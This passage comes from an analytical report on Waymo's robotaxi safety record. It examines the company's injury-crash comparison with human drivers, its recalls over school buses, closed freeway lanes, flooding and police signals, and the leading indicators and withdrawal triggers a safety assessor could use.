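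The intervals do not cover errors in the benchmark. The largest adjustment to the benchmark is the correction for unreported injuries, without which the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The airbag figures have no such correction and also show an 82% reduction.

Waymo's advantage varies greatly by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with a benchmark of 404, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. The gap is smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with 169, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The hub's summary does not separate robotaxis that hit the car ahead from those hit from behind. An assessor would want to know the difference, because a false intervention that makes a robotaxi brake hard could cause it to be hit from behind.

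Waymo's record does not yet establish a lower death rate. By the earlier formula, 275 million miles without a death would support a rate no higher than the US average. Waymo has driven 271 million miles, but it does not report deaths separately and says that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Up to three of its serious crashes could have been fatal. Three fatal crashes in 271 million miles would be 1.1 per 100 million, about the national death rate, although the national rate counts people killed rather than fatal crashes and includes freeways and rural roads.

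Waymo also points to simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulations are useful evidence about the ways people cause fatal crashes, but they cannot reveal new kinds of fatal crash that only a robotaxi would cause.

### What the average combines

The 82% reduction is an average over cities that differ widely. Waymo's injury rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles. A developer entering a new city cannot assume the average reduction, because the reduction in each city depends as much on the local drivers as on the car.

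The miles also span many software versions. The previous update from Waymo (2026) covered just over 220 million miles through March, so the fleet drove roughly 50 million more in the next three months. If its injury rate had doubled in those months, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%.

Waymo replies that dividing the miles into smaller groups weakens the statistics, and that researchers commonly pool versions of a safety technology. That is a good reason not to divide the three serious crashes, but a weaker reason not to divide the injury crashes, because Waymo would normally have about 34 of them in 50 million miles, and a rise to 68 would be easy to detect. An assessor could therefore learn much more about the current software from quarterly injury rates.

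The comparison also doesn't show how the results vary with speed, because it pools all surface streets and excludes freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too little for a separate result. None of the reductions above applies to the roads from which California later barred Waymo's cars.

### Criticism and replies

Waymo chose the methods and published the results, but academic journals have reviewed the methods and other researchers can download the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, independently compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places and years, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes overall, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin.

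Waymo's hub shows 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin through June 2026. The two studies count different crashes over different years, so both can be right. Still, the Austin result is a reason not to apply an overall figure to every city.

The earlier objection that human averages include drunk drivers and old cars applies here too. Waymo accepts that its comparison measures the change from current driving. It cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. A study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re addresses the age of the cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference. The study is not fully independent because Swiss Re worked on it with Waymo.

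Robotaxis also sometimes drive empty, so fewer people are at risk of injury. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags open whether or not the car is occupied. The similar reduction in airbag crashes makes this reply convincing.

According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The benchmark covers similar roads, so the comparison is fair, but it is not evidence that the cars are safe elsewhere. The hub also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, such as a collision it caused between two other cars.

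Waymo says the hub does not establish that its cars are "safe enough". Its safety case is meant to show that. Failures that caused no crash are a better test of the safety case, because they show which hazards Waymo had not controlled.

### Passing stopped school buses

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars stopped or slowed for school buses and then drove on while the buses still had their red lights flashing or stop arms out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, traces this to an interaction between two features. An older feature made the car move when it was blocking a priority vehicle such as a bus. A software release dated 20 August changed how the car predicted what other road users intended to do, and the software then sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus and should move.

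A check for collisions would have found nothing wrong if the lane beside the bus was empty. The missing knowledge was that a stop arm forbids passing the bus even when the way looks clear, because a child may step out from behind it. The cars had probably recognised the buses and their signals, since they had begun to yield. This inference fits the stated cause, which was a wrong choice between two goals.

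The recall report does not mention Waymo's onboard validation layer, which is supposed to check paths against traffic laws. The layer may have lacked this rule, or it may have relied on the same judgement that the car was blocking the bus. An assessor would need to know which, because the fix would be another rule in the first case and a more independent monitor in the second.

Waymo's field monitoring found the first known event, which occurred on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October after noticing that such events had become more frequent. The company began installing a correction on 5 November, 44 days after the first known event, and finished on 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises moving out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. According to NHTSA, validation was successful, but the report gives no test scenarios or pass rates. It lists 12 police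 citations and no collisions. The last citation was on 14 November, and the report does not identify which software that car was running.

A test of the prediction software alone might well have shown an improvement. The danger appeared only when the older feature received the new predictions.

### Entering closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones both before and after a correction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026, when cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

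The stated cause was that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. A collision check could have detected the cones, workers and machines, but it would accept a path into an empty closed lane. To reject that path, the car had to treat the whole area behind a row of cones as closed.

The two causes need different monitors. If the car recognised the zone and entered anyway, a fixed rule that the planner could not override would have stopped it. If the perception system did not recognise the zone, a rule using the same perception would have failed too. Waymo's account does not include the number of events from each cause.

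The June correction improved recognition, raised the priority of construction zones, and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. It began updating the cars on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The recall report describes these changes but gives no results from testing them.

Eight more closed-lane events followed between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to a federal filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On 9 November, three cars entered lanes closed off with cones.

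California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department also considered a car that appeared to try to get around a Highway Patrol traffic break, in which police hold back traffic. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder. A collision check might have found the shoulder clear, but the car needed to recognize that the police were holding everyone back. The ban remains until Waymo shows the department that it has taken effective corrective action.

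*Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the subsequent nationwide pause affected five of Waymo's 13 operating areas. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that, as of 30 November, the recall for closed lanes covered all 4,488 driverless cars and had no final fix. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the October and November events.

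The November events do not prove that the June correction was useless. To measure its effect, an assessor would need to know how many closures the cars met before and after the correction, and how many they handled correctly. Showing that a car enters at most one in every 1,000 closed lanes it meets would take about 3,000 closures without an entry, by the same reasoning as for miles without a death.

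Those closures also have to be separate, because the formula for test miles assumes independent failures. A fleet can repeat one error many times within an hour. Seven cars entered closed lanes on one day in May because they all ran software with the same weakness. After the first car enters a closed lane, the operator could prevent repeats by keeping every other car away from that road.

### Flooded roads and police signals

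On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The car therefore perceived the hazard but responded wrongly. A monitor that detects objects rising from the road would probably have missed the water, because water is flat. The car needed a rule to stop unless it could establish that the water was shallow.

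That same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This narrowed the operational design domain while engineers worked on a permanent fix. The school-bus report lists no comparable restriction during the 44 days before the correction. Waymo could perhaps have kept cars away from school-bus routes when children were travelling.

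The second November recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directing traffic at intersections signaled them by hand. If the traffic light is green and the intersection is clear, a car that drives on will pass both a collision check and a simple check for red lights. The monitor therefore has to account for an officer's signals overriding the light. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo handled this recall with a software update.

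Some earlier recalls did involve collisions. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* lists low-speed crashes involving gates, chains and utility poles. A good geometric check should prevent many of these, though a thin chain may fall between lidar beams. The article also mentions federal investigations after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in January 2026.

### Other driverless services

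In the United States, operators of automated driving systems must report crashes to NHTSA, so the same federal database should include crashes by Tesla's, Zoox's and Waymo's driverless cars. Calculating a crash rate also requires the miles driven, and a fair comparison requires a human benchmark for the same streets. Waymo publishes all of this. No comparable public dataset appears to exist for Tesla, Zoox or the Chinese operators.

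An assessor would also have to separate Tesla's driverless miles from those with a person on board who could intervene. NHTSA's reporting rules do not cover crashes in China, and total rides or kilometres there are of little use without crash counts by severity. An assessor therefore cannot rank these services by safety, and a shorter list of known failures is not evidence that a service has had fewer failures.

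Even with full disclosure, small fleets would struggle to show much about their safety because they drive too few miles. According to a California State Assembly paper, all driverless testing in the state totalled 4.192 million miles in the year to November 2025. At the average human rates on Waymo's hub, drivers would have about 16 injury crashes in that many miles, but only 0.9 serious ones. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 41% chance of no serious crash over that distance.

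### Indicators and reasons to withdraw a service

Serious crashes are too rare to give early warning, so an assessor needs leading indicators (measures that can change before anyone is hurt), though none is reliable alone.

| Indicator | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor interventions, by cause | A change in the errors that the monitor catches | It can fall while the errors that the monitor misses increase |
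| Near misses, such as passing a person too closely | Danger without a crash | An empty closed lane produces none |
| Violations per opportunity, such as per stopped school bus | Missing rules or context | The developer must also find opportunities that the car did not recognise |
| Errors found by reviewing ordinary drives | Hazards that caused no alarm | A learned reviewer may share the car's weaknesses |
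| Citations and police complaints | Evidence from outside the car's software | They arrive late and cover few events |

Waymo's failures show why the third kind is needed. A car passing a school bus or entering an empty lane may never come close to hitting anyone, so crashes and near misses could both stay at zero. Waymo found the school-bus fault because it tracked how often its cars passed extended stop arms.

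The developer should decide in advance what result will end or restrict a service. Suppose it claims that its cars enter at most one closed lane in 1,000, and the fleet meets 2,000 separate closures in a month. If the claim is true, the cars should enter no more than two of them on average. If the closures are also independent, the chance of six or more entries is less than 2%, so six would be strong evidence against the claim. Three cars entering the same closure count as one entry in this test, even though each car endangers the workers.

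Waiting for statistical proof is hard to justify when one entry could kill a worker. A stricter trigger could respond to one entry by closing the stretch of road where it happened to the fleet, and to an entry at a second site by suspending freeway driving. This would cause some unnecessary suspensions, but the cars could continue driving on city streets. California's department likewise acted without waiting for a collision.

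Public authorities can also set triggers. Sierra Daily News describes California rules that let local emergency officials declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave or avoid. A company whose cars violate the zone may have its permit restricted or suspended. The zone works even if a car cannot recognise the emergency, provided the instruction reaches the car in time.

### What a fleet record can establish about one component

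Waymo's crash rate depends on its perception, planner, monitor, fallback, maps, remote staff and decisions about where to drive. Suppose one car's planner makes a potentially fatal error every 100,000 miles, and its monitor and fallback handle 99.9% of them. Another car's planner makes one every million miles, and its monitor and fallback handle 99%. Both cars have one unhandled error per 100 million miles, so their crash records would look the same. But if both monitors stopped working, the first car would be ten times as dangerous as the second.

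A fleet's crash record can still put an upper limit on the estimated harm from a component. Seven pedestrian injury crashes in 271 million miles imply, with 95% confidence, a rate of no more than about 5 per 100 million miles. The rate of such crashes caused by perception can be no higher than this on the same streets and with the same mix of software. The record does not measure how often perception missed a pedestrian who then stepped back or whom another sensor detected in time.

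To assess the components separately, the developer has to record each one's output whenever the monitor intervenes, and in a random sample of ordinary driving. Reviewers can then estimate how often the planner proposed a dangerous path and how often the monitor missed it. They could not use these logs to separate the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning in Waymo's planner, because the company uses both to train it. To do that, they would need tests of planner versions trained in different ways, run on the same scenarios with the monitor on and off.
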